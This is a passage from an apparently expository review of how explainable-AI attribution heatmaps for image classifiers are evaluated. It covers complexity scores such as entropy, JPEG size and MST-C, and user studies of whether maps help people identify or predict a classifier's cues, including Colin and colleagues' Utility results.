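A map's complexity can be measured by its file size when saved as a JPEG, with a smaller file indicating a simpler map. JPEG divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each square as a mixture of wave patterns and stores the finest waves less precisely. A smooth patch needs only a few coarse waves, but isolated points need many fine ones. Grad-CAM maps, which show blobs, should therefore produce smaller files than gradient saliency maps, which show scattered specks.

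The position of the pixels now matters. The 4 by 4 grid is too small for JPEG, but a cruder compression method shows the effect. Suppose a program reads the grid row by row and stores the length of each run of equal pixels. The block in the middle gives five runs, with lengths 5, 2, 2, 2 and 5. The corners give seven, with lengths 1, 2, 1, 8, 1, 2 and 1.

The size of a JPEG file is only a rough substitute for the length of the shortest program. A fine checkerboard has a very short description, "alternate black and white", but JPEG has to store the pattern again for every square block of the image. The file size also changes with the colours, resolution and quality setting chosen for the image, while the entropy of the underlying array stays the same.

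### Spread and cohesion

Mesgari and colleagues designed a score called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C) specifically to measure how the marked pixels are arranged. They assume that a map is easier to read if its strongest pixels cover a small area and form a few tight clusters.

The program ignores the signs of the attributions and keeps the strongest 20 per cent of pixels. It then draws the convex hull around them, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the selected pixels. If $A$ is the area of the hull, the first term is

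$$q_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}$$

Next, the program connects the selected pixels with a minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the pixels together, like the cheapest road network between a number of towns. If there are $N$ pixels and the links have a total length of $L$, the second term is

$$q_{\text{cohesion}} = \frac{N}{L}$$

The score is the product of the two terms, and a higher score means a more compact map:

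$$\text{MST-C} = q_{\text{spread}} \cdot q_{\text{cohesion}} = \frac{N}{L \sqrt{A}}$$

On the 4 by 4 grid, the four marked pixels are the selected ones, and neighbouring pixels are a distance of 1 apart. For the block, the hull is a square with sides of 1 and an area of 1, and the tree has three links of length 1, so the score is $4 / (3 \times 1) = 1.33$. For the corners, the hull has sides of 3 and an area of 9, and the tree has three links of length 3, so the score is $4 / (9 \times 3) = 0.15$. MST-C therefore gives different scores to two maps that have the same entropy and Gini index.

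Mesgari and colleagues multiply the result by the length of the image's diagonal to get more convenient numbers. They computed scores for 250 everyday photographs and three networks. On ResNet34, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM averaged 265 and integrated gradients 116. Three variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family that includes ε-LRP, scored between 131 and 145. The published scores are about 100 times higher than the formula gives, but a constant factor doesn't affect how the methods compare.

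Most of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the spread term. The hull area column evidently lists square roots, since its value for integrated gradients is 220, close to the photographs' side length of 224 pixels. If so, the hull covers about 97 per cent of the photograph for integrated gradients and about 31 per cent for Grad-CAM. Cohesion differs less, at roughly 0.8 for integrated gradients and 1.0 for Grad-CAM. Cohesion can hardly exceed 1.0, because a tree linking 10,000 pixels on a grid has a length of at least 9,999.

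A convex hull also includes the empty space between marked regions. In a photograph of a husky surrounded by snow, a correct map would mark a ring of snow. The hull around that ring includes the animal and nearly everything else, so the map gets a low spread term, even though it is easy to see that it marks the background. An incorrect map that marked a blob over the animal's face would score better. MST-C measures compactness, which is only one of the things that can make a map legible.

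The 20 per cent threshold selects the same number of pixels from every map of a given size and discards the differences in strength among them. Two maps whose strongest fifth lies in the same place therefore get the same score, even if one has a single dominant peak and the other a flat plateau. Squaring a map's values lowers its entropy but does not change its MST-C. Mesgari and colleagues varied the threshold from 10 to 90 per cent and found that the ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable, although Grad-CAM's score rose quickly at strict thresholds.

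Mesgari and colleagues also report that MST-C is biased towards blobs. In one experiment, they used a version of LRP that ignores the learned weights in the lowest layers of the network and spreads the relevance evenly instead. The more layers they treated this way, the coarser the maps became. MST-C was highest, at 308, with ten such layers, but they thought the maps looked best with about one. They argue that even blurry blobs that are hard to understand are still highly legible, because they have large connected areas and strong contrast.

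The measures differ in direction and in what they take into account:

| Measure | A simple map scores | Uses the position of pixels | Needs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | low | no | no |
| Gini index | high | no | no |
| Effective complexity | low | only through the model | yes |
| JPEG file size | low | yes | no |
| MST-C | high | yes | no |

### Which method makes the simplest maps?

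The answer depends on the measure. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 attribution methods using 20 scores, including entropy, the Gini index and effective complexity. For images, they used ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and a third collection, with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They ranked the methods on each score and averaged the ranks. The next table sets the averages for complexity beside the results of Mesgari and colleagues for ResNet34:

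| Method | MST-C (high is compact) | Average complexity rank of 17 (1 is simplest) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 12 |
| LRP | 131–145 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 116 | 3 |
| Expected gradients | 116 | 17 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on MST-C but twelfth in the benchmark, behind integrated gradients, whose maps look like scattered points. Grad-CAM's smooth blobs spread attribution over thousands of neighbouring pixels, so they score as complex on entropy and the Gini index. Gradient saliency has an average rank of 12.3, almost level with Grad-CAM's, although most viewers could tell their maps apart.

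Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, has practically the same MST-C score as integrated gradients, but it comes last in the benchmark while integrated gradients comes third. This may be because integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels exactly zero attribution, while averaging over many baselines leaves a little attribution almost everywhere. MST-C discards such faint values, but entropy and the Gini index include them.

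The two studies used different networks and images, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Klein and colleagues found that most rankings changed little between networks and datasets, but that the rankings of Grad-CAM and related methods changed more between networks. Grad-CAM's position in the table might therefore shift somewhat if only ResNet34 were used.

Klein and colleagues distrust their own complexity rankings. The three scores almost always agreed about a method, but that may only be because all three treat each pixel separately and favour methods that mark the fewest single pixels. When Klein and colleagues looked at the maps, they found Grad-CAM's more localised and less noisy than the rankings suggested. They suspect that the scores work on tiny images, for which they were first proposed, but not on larger ones, and they recommend either new measures or careful user studies.

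Mesgari and colleagues found that MST-C mostly agrees with the older scores when the method stays the same. For one variant of LRP, the correlation between MST-C and the Gini index across photographs was 0.85, so photographs that get more concentrated values also tend to get more compact maps. The reversal appears when researchers compare different methods, which is when they want a score to help them choose.

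Although LRP ranked first for low complexity, it ranked between 11th and 16th of 17 on ten of the benchmark's 11 faithfulness scores. It ranked first on the other. Klein and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. They explain that LRP tends to mark very few pixels, which gives its maps good complexity scores but leaves out some pixels that matter to the network. They attribute the trade-off partly to how the complexity scores are defined.

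Expected gradients is the opposite, with an average faithfulness rank of about 6 and the worst complexity rank. But other methods don't show this trade-off. DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's maps over several baselines, had an average rank of about 5 for faithfulness and 7 for complexity. DeepLIFT ranked second on complexity and had a middling average rank of about 7 on faithfulness. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that simpler maps have to be less faithful.

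MST-C had no consistent correlation with ROAD, the faithfulness score that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, or with a localisation score, which checks whether a map falls inside an object's outline. The lack of correlation with ROAD doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' finding that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD result. Song and colleagues changed the maps and compared average results, whereas Mesgari and colleagues looked for a correlation across individual photographs. A bias can shift a method's average result without determining which of its maps score best.

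### Do the scores match what people see?

The link between entropy and perceived complexity is mostly an assumption. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such definitions, calls entropy convenient to compute but leaves open whether it matches how people think of complexity.

MST-C also lacks direct evidence. Mesgari and colleagues write that it quantifies which heatmaps people perceive as legible, but they tested no participants. They compared its scores with those of other formulas and with their own impression of example maps, and they name a user study as future work. They also treat legibility as a precursor to understanding, so even a successful study of legibility would not show whether compact maps help people predict a model's behavior.

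One of the studies they cite in support, *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), did involve people. Its 90 participants each viewed Grad-CAM maps for 60 photographs. For each photograph, they saw an outline of the object and nine versions of the map with different display settings, and selected the versions that captured the object. They accepted more versions when the map was "binary-like", with values close to the maximum or minimum. They were also more willing to accept a map that marked too much than one that marked too little.

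This supports the idea that clear contrast helps, but only for Grad-CAM and only for judgements of whether a map matches an object. These judgements are closer to a measure of plausibility than of understanding, because the participants did not have to work out what the network relied on.

Zhao and colleagues also used a different kind of entropy, which measures how varied the brightness levels in a map are, not how the attribution is distributed over the pixels. The two can give opposite results. If all 16 pixels of the 4 by 4 grid have the same value, the entropy used by Bhatt and colleagues is at its maximum of 2.77, because the attribution is spread as widely as possible. The entropy of the brightness levels is zero, because there is only one level. A finding about one kind of entropy therefore isn't evidence for the other.

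Researchers have studied file size more, but on other kinds of pictures. *Visual Complexity and Affect* describes it as one of the simplest and most common computational measures of visual complexity, but suggests that methods closer to the brain's early visual processing, such as edge detection, would be more appropriate. *Examining Complexity across Domains* compared the file sizes of 96 photographs with people's ratings of their complexity. The rank correlation was 0.52 for JPEG and 0.29 for GIF, another compression format.

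The correlation between file size and rated complexity also depends on the type of picture. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty, and encounter* reports correlations for JPEG size of 0.67 for line drawings, 0.58 for greyscale pictures and 0.61 for colour pictures. For line drawings, GIF size had a higher correlation, 0.78, because the format suits images with sharp transitions. A scattered gradient map has many isolated points and little resemblance to a photograph or a line drawing, so none of these figures applies to it directly.

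Colin and colleagues cite earlier research to show that Kolmogorov complexity correlates well with people's ratings of natural images. But the study they cite for the correlation, *Image Complexity Measure Based on Visual Attention* (Perreira Da Silva, Courboulay and Estraillier, 2011), measured complexity by how long people looked at an image in a description task. It found that eye movements and models of attention estimated this complexity well. Colin and colleagues also cite *Confounds in pictorial sets* (Forsythe, Mulhern and Sawey, 2008), which found that people's ratings are biased because familiarity and learning influence how complex a shape seems. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not perfectly reflect the visual complexity people perceive.

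The closest evidence on heatmaps comes from Chu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* They collected 1,800 charts, maps, diagrams and other visualisations, and had 349 people choose the more complex image from each of a series of pairs. They tested how well 12 image measures predicted the resulting complexity scores. Edge density, the number of distinct colours and the number of corners contributed most, and all 12 measures together explained 41 per cent of the variation in the scores. Neither compressed file size nor the entropy of the brightness levels was a significant predictor.

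File size may have failed partly because it overlaps with the other measures. A picture full of edges also compresses badly, so file size adds less to a statistical model that already includes edge density. Chu and colleagues warn that a small coefficient doesn't prove a measure unimportant.

They also analysed 185 heatmaps with continuous colours separately and found that the best predictor was feature congestion, a measure of clutter that combines local variation in colour, contrast and orientation. Like MST-C, it takes the arrangement of a picture into account, but it doesn't use a threshold or favour a single blob. Participants judged only how detailed or intricate the heatmaps looked, not which region each one marked, and a map can be both detailed and intricate and still make it obvious where to look.

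## How can one test whether people find the features behind a decision?

To test whether people have found what a model relies on, an experimenter has to set a task that they can get wrong. Ratings of how intricate a heatmap looks cannot show this. After volunteers have studied heatmaps of the husky classifier, for example, the experimenter could ask whether the background affects the classifier's answers, whether they would put the classifier into use, which animal they recognise in the marked part of a photograph, or what the classifier will answer for a new photograph.

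Researchers have asked people to say what matters to a classifier, advise whether to use it, predict its answers, and recognise the animal in the part of the photograph that the map marks. A volunteer who has worked out that the classifier relies on snow will do well on the first three tasks, but this knowledge won't help with the fourth, because a correct map marks only snow. Many studies also ask people to judge whether a model's answer is right, which people can often do from the photograph alone.

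### Naming the relevant feature

An experimenter can score participants' answers to "does the background matter?" only by knowing which features the model uses. This is difficult to know with natural photographs, which also let participants guess from what they know about animals. *Two4Two* (2021) names this prior knowledge as a confounding factor and introduces a generator of synthetic pictures for such experiments.

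*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used the generator to test 240 people. Its pictures show two invented animals built from eight blocks. One pair of legs points inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The generator can independently set the animal's leg position, colour, block shape and posture, as well as the background colour.

Leg position runs from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so leg position alone doesn't determine the class between 0.48 and 0.52. In that range, Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so colour could help a network tell them apart. The shape of the blocks also varied with leg position, but added no information about the class. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

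A network may not learn to use every cue in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the network's output changed. Changing the legs reversed the answer for 41.7 per cent of pictures, colour for 7.1 per cent, block shape for 3.9 per cent and background for 2.6 per cent. Bending the animal's body, which should have been irrelevant, reversed it for 3.6 per cent, almost as many as block shape. But changing block shape moved the network's score in a fairly consistent direction, while bending moved it at random. Even with synthetic pictures, the experimenter has to decide how strong or consistent an effect must be for an attribute to count as relevant. In this study, the correct answers were that legs, colour and block shape matter, and that background and posture don't.

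Each participant watched tutorial videos, studied pictures with one of three aids, and then rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The simplest aid was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into columns by how certain the network was that each showed one animal or the other. Another group saw counterfactuals, altered versions of a picture that show what would change the network's answer. The remaining group saw "concepts", rows of example pictures in which the software highlighted regions that produce a similar pattern of activity inside the network.

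After Sixt and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the task, 192 participants remained. They answered 80.8 per cent of questions correctly with the plain grid and 84.5 per cent with counterfactuals, a difference that was not significant. With counterfactuals, 82 per cent identified the role of colour, compared with 59 per cent with the grid. For the background, 79 per cent were correct with counterfactuals and 96 per cent with the grid. The counterfactual pictures also changed the background very slightly, and 12 people took this as a sign that the background mattered.

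The concepts group got 32.2 per cent right, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. About 81 per cent of them called the background relevant and 68 per cent called colour irrelevant, so the highlighting seems to have misled them.

The study did not test attribution maps, but its concept displays also highlighted regions. One participant pointed out that when the animal was highlighted and the background wasn't, the reason could be colour, shape or rotation. A heatmap has the same problem, because an animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels. The success of the plain grid shows that people can learn a lot about a model just from seeing its answers, so any test of heatmaps needs a comparison group that sees the answers without the maps.

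Naming the relevant feature is the most direct of the four tasks, but the questions hint at which features might matter. A participant who would never have thought about the background has to consider it once asked about it. In practice, a developer inspecting a classifier usually has no list of candidate features.

### Noticing a cue that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether people notice a fault without such a hint. They trained networks on images in which an irrelevant cue (a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background) always accompanied one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes. They called a network "spurious" if this changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and "normal"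 if none of the cues did so more than 10 per cent of the time.

In the user study, 200 people assessed classifiers of dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on such cues and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw TCAV scores, which show how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control condition showed only the classifier's predictions. The median ratings were:

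| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the spurious model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject it. Rejection is a strict standard. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of the spurious model was one point lower than with no explanation, for both warned and unwarned participants. They mark the result for unwarned participants as statistically significant. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, although a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

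The maps may not have justified more than doubt. Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not, so a viewer who saw the tag highlighted had little reason to conclude that the network was using it. Some of the similarity may come from large blank areas shared by the real and ideal maps. For the blurred background, the score was only 0.30 even when the network relied on the blur.

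A heatmap can only mark a tag that is in the picture, so someone who looks at photographs of untagged dogs may see nothing suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attribution maps only to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, on images that contain that cue.

A recommendation also depends on more than what the participant has found. Sixt and colleagues chose not to ask whether a model was fit for use because people in their pilot studies approved a model even when they knew it was biased. Someone in the dog study could likewise have noticed the tag and still given the classifier a 4, while someone else could have missed the tag and given it a 2 because of a few odd predictions. The ratings alone therefore don't show who noticed the tag.

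### Recognising the object from the marked part

Another way to test a heatmap is to hide everything except its strongest pixels and ask people what they see. Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, did this with 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They blacked out all but 5 per cent of each photograph. Participants read a label, such as "desert", for one second, then saw the visible part and pressed a key to say whether it matched.

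Müller and colleagues chose some of the visible parts with Grad-CAM and XRAI, the method that scores whole regions. They used both to explain the decisions of a ResNet-152 network. The other visible parts came from people in an earlier study, who had either looked at the important areas while a camera tracked their eyes or drawn an outline around those areas.

In the first experiment, 24 people could often reject a wrong label by elimination, since even an unidentifiable dark square is clearly not part of a desert. For the second, with 24 new people, Müller and colleagues took each wrong label from the same kind of scene, so that a piece of a lighthouse came with either "lighthouse" or "windmill". The error rates in the second experiment, in per cent, were:

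| Method for choosing the visible 5 per cent | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |
| People's gaze | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| People's drawings | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

Grad-CAM did worst for objects, and XRAI did worst for indoor scenes. The parts of the image that each method left visible may explain this. Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to pick out the dishes on the table, while XRAI picked out chair seats, table legs and windows, which could belong to many rooms.

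Müller and colleagues then gave the same image parts to the network. For indoor scenes, the correct class was never among its five most likely answers, whichever method had chosen the visible part. The network had a harder task than the participants, because it had to choose from 365 classes. But the contrast still shows that people can succeed without knowing how the network decides. They recognised dining rooms because they know that plates go on dining tables.

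For the husky classifier, participants would do better on this task with a false map than with a correct one. A correct map would leave a patch of snow visible, and participants could only guess whether it came from a photograph of a wolf or a husky. They could answer almost perfectly with a false map that marked the animal's face. The task measures whether a map shows something recognisable, which is closer to plausibility than to usefulness. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether heatmaps are useful, because no group worked without them.

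In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) tested recognition with a game. Each photograph started out almost black, and every four seconds the software revealed more pixels, beginning with those the map ranked highest. Players had one minute and 15 steps to type the object's name. In all, 76 people played 3,836 rounds with 102 photographs from 17 classes. Some rounds used maps made by people who had marked the parts that best identified the object.

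Players recognised the object in 84 per cent of rounds with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), 81 per cent with the human maps and 75 per cent with occlusion. The rate was 88 per cent for ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with examples it has learned, but its maps revealed more of the picture. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods offer people "a nearly equivalent depth of understanding". But the players only had to name objects, not predict or describe what the network did.

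The LRP maps correlated only weakly with the human maps, and the occlusion and ProtoPNet maps often didn't correlate with them at all. Any one of several parts of an object can evidently be enough to identify it, so a map could mark the wrong part and still do well in the game. Dawoud and colleagues also warn that showing only the top 10 to 15 per cent of pixels may hide evidence that a network relies on an accidental cue, which someone inspecting the husky classifier would need to see.

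Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that the heatmaps helped less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped only when the AI's prediction was wrong, so an experiment in which the AI is nearly always right could miss most of the benefit.

### Predicting the model on new photographs

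Colin and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. The predictions are scored against the classifier's actual answers, so nobody needs to know which features it uses, as they would if people were asked to name the relevant feature. The same test therefore works for a synthetic example or for a network whose strategy is unknown.

Each participant completed three sessions. A session began with five training photographs, each shown with the classifier's answer and, for most groups, a heatmap. The participant then saw seven new photographs, without answers or heatmaps, and predicted the classifier's answer for each one. That session's training examples remained available during the test, so participants did not have to rely on memory.

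Colin and colleagues left the heatmaps out of the test because a map can reveal the answer, for instance by showing a bright dot in the left corner for "wolf" and in the right corner for "husky". Without the maps, participants need a rule they can apply to the photographs alone.

People might also do well just because they know what wolves look like. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Anyone who ignored the classifier and named the actual species would then score 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The researchers did this for the two animal tasks, but did not explicitly control for prior knowledge in a task about leaves, because they did not expect lay participants to know botany.

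Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from the six methods described at the start, a baseline group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier. These control maps came from a model of human attention and marked whatever was likely to catch the eye. If any coloured overlay made people study the photographs more carefully, the control group would also have beaten the baseline. Each person took part in only one group, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another kind of map.

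Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1.40 each for five to eight minutes' work. They excluded people who failed a practice round with pictures of cats, a quiz on the instructions, or a check during the test that used a photograph from the current training set, whose answer was still available. They analysed data from 242 people for the task with huskies and wolves, 240 for the one with leaves and 241 for the one with foxes. The results therefore describe attentive people who could already use a heatmap in an easy case.

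### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues express the benefit of a map as a ratio. After $K$ training photographs, it is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without maps}}$$

Accuracy here means agreement with the classifier. A ratio of 1 means the maps made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people who trained with them did worse.

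The overall Utility score combines the three sessions by taking the area under the curve of these ratios. Adding up the accuracies and dividing the totals gives the published scores to within 0.01. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, participants were right 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the time in the three sessions. The baseline group was right 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent of the time. The score is therefore

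$$\text{Utility} = \frac{77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1}{55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9} = \frac{247.4}{184.8} = 1.34$$

People who trained with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy in their predictions, compared with 61.6 per cent for people who trained without maps.

The highest possible Utility depends on how well people do without maps, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Perfect predictions would give a Utility of 100 / 61.6, or 1.62, for huskies and wolves, but only 1.33 for leaves, where the baseline group averaged 75.2 per cent. SmoothGrad had a lower Utility for leaves (1.13) than for huskies and wolves (1.20), even though it closed more of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy for leaves (about 40 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent). This problem does not affect comparisons within a single task, because every method has the same baseline.

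### Three scenarios, three different results

For each task, Colin and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the average results of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. They then used Tukey's test to compare each kind of map with the baseline, which allows for the number of comparisons. The table gives the Utility scores, with the p-value wherever a method did significantly better than the baseline:

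| Maps seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 (p < 0.001) | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 (p = 0.01) | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 (p = 0.034) | 1.13 (p = 0.007) | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 (p = 0.03) | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 (p = 0.004) | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

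The first scenario tested whether heatmaps help people detect a bias, using the classifier that relied on snow and grass. The groups differed clearly (F(7, 234) = 9.19, p < 0.001), and Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped. The control group's score of 0.95 suggests that just having a map to look at did not help. Colin and colleagues infer from this score that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but that conclusion is less safe because they report no significant difference between this group and the baseline, and the control group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves.

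The second scenario tested whether people could pick up a strategy they did not already know. The classifier told apart leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, a problem palaeobotanists face with fossils. Colin and colleagues chose families that people can't separate by outline, so that participants would need finer details such as the veins or the edge. The groups again differed (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < 0.001), but this time gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped participants, and gradient saliency moved from joint last among the six methods to joint first.

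The third scenario used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, two species that a ResNet-50 network often confuses. Participants had to work out when the network would be wrong. No method helped, and the groups did not differ significantly (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > 0.05). With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but none of the six methods had a Utility score above 1.00, so there was no sign of one. To look for an explanation, Colin and colleagues then compared the Utility scores with measures of faithfulness, complexity and perceptual similarity.

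### Coarse maps for coarse cues

Colin and colleagues suggest that a map helps when its level of detail suits the size of the cue, which would explain why Grad-CAM led for huskies and wolves while gradient saliency led for leaves. Snow and grass fill large areas, which Grad-CAM and occlusion show as whole regions and gradient saliency breaks up into specks. SmoothGrad joins the specks, and it was useful for huskies and wolves.

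The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins or on the leaf's edge, which are only a few pixels wide. Gradient saliency can mark these thin features precisely. SmoothGrad had no broken-up areas to repair, and it scored no higher than gradient saliency. Grad-CAM's stretched grid and occlusion's large squares covered much of the surrounding leaf along with the veins. According to Colin and colleagues, people seemed to need more time to pick up the fine features from these maps.

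The explanation fits the husky results better than the leaf results. On leaves, Grad-CAM and occlusion both scored 1.10, and integrated gradients scored 1.11. Only the integrated gradients result is significant, but this doesn't show that the method is better. After the first five leaves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.2 per cent for gradient saliency, so they learned almost as quickly. The two tasks differed in the network, the photographs and the participants' knowledge, as well as in the size of the cue. A cleaner test would use the same photographs for both tasks and train one classifier to use a large cue and another to use a small one.

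### What correct predictions leave open

Colin and colleagues gave each task only two possible answers because more classes would have made it harder to follow. They note that any larger problem can be restated as one class against all the others. But a very crude rule can be enough to separate two classes. Someone who has noticed that the husky classifier labels bright photographs "wolf" will usually predict its output correctly, without realising that the brightness comes from snow.

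The training was also short, which may have affected the ranking of the methods. After five photographs of huskies and wolves, people who had seen gradient saliency maps were right 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the baseline group. By the third session they were right 73.3 per cent of the time, about ten points above the baseline and level with the integrated gradients group. The specks in these maps may have been hard, but not impossible, to learn from. Training ended after fifteen photographs, so we can't tell whether this group would eventually have caught up with the Grad-CAM group, which was already at 77.6 per cent after the first session.

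Most developers who inspect a classifier will spend more than eight minutes on it and know more about machine learning than the average online participant. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful map for a novice may not be the most useful for an expert. For example, a developer who knows that gradient maps tend to be noisy might read specks scattered across the snow as a sign that the whole background matters.

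Accurate prediction is also only an indirect sign that someone has found the right feature. The baseline group was right about 78.6 per cent of the leaves in the last session without seeing any maps, and we cannot tell from the score what these people were looking at. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the answers of a simulated AI that classified line graphs by a pattern the experimenters had built in. Some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Unlike Colin and colleagues, the experimenters also showed heatmaps during the test, so these participants may have found some regularity in the maps that worked just as well as the true pattern. Asking participants to name the feature after the predictions would help to identify such cases, at least when the experimenter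 knows the correct answer.

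## Do complexity, perceptual similarity or faithfulness predict where maps fail people?

Heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's output for huskies and wolves and for leaves, but not for foxes. Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps' faithfulness, complexity or perceptual similarity could explain the difference. They plotted each against Utility, with one point for each of the six methods in each of the three tasks.

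A developer could use such a property to predict which method's maps will help most with a particular classifier, or when no method's maps will help. The 18 points give much less evidence about the second use, because there were only three tasks and the maps failed in only one of them.

### Were the fox maps unfaithful?

People can't learn a classifier's rule from a map that marks pixels the classifier didn't use, so unfaithful maps could explain the failure on foxes. To test this, Colin and colleagues computed Deletion for each method and subtracted it from 1, so that a higher number meant a more faithful map.

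The fox maps did not stand out. Across the methods, faithfulness was weakly related to Utility, and if anything slightly negatively. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the highest faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues conclude that current faithfulness scores poorly predict how useful a method will be.

The slightly negative relation may come from the kind of map that Deletion favours. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, scored the same six methods on ImageNet photographs. The table sets those scores beside the Utility scores for huskies and wolves:

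| Method | Utility, huskies and wolves | Deletion, ImageNet (low is good) | Insertion, ImageNet (high is good) | μFidelity, ImageNet (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.036 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.026 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.035 |
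| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.023 |

The four methods that compute a gradient for every pixel score better on Deletion than Grad-CAM and occlusion, the two methods that helped people most with huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM and occlusion score much better on Insertion. The μFidelity scores are all below 0.04, out of a maximum of 1, so they hardly separate the methods. These scores come from a different network and different photographs, so they can't be used to re-run the husky analysis. They do show how faithfulness could look harmful if a metric gives better scores to scattered maps but smooth maps help people more with the task.

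The scores also depend on details of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists three: how large a piece of the image the software alters at a time, what it replaces that piece with, and whether it tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice makes little difference when a classifier is nearly always right, but in the two animal tasks the classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so the two versions could give very different results.

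Even a reliable null result would not mean that people can do without faithful maps, because all six methods in the analysis compute their maps from the classifier. People who trained on huskies and wolves with control maps, which had no connection to the classifier, predicted its output correctly 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for Grad-CAM. Whether a map depends on the classifier may therefore matter a great deal, even if small differences in Deletion among maps that do depend on it do not.

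Colin and colleagues say that too strong a focus on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness, which they call "rather alarming for the field". Their data can't establish this, because Grad-CAM and gradient saliency differ in resolution, smoothness and the size of the regions they mark, as well as in their Deletion scores. To show that faithfulness itself makes maps less useful, an experimenter would have to make maps more faithful without changing how easy they are to read.

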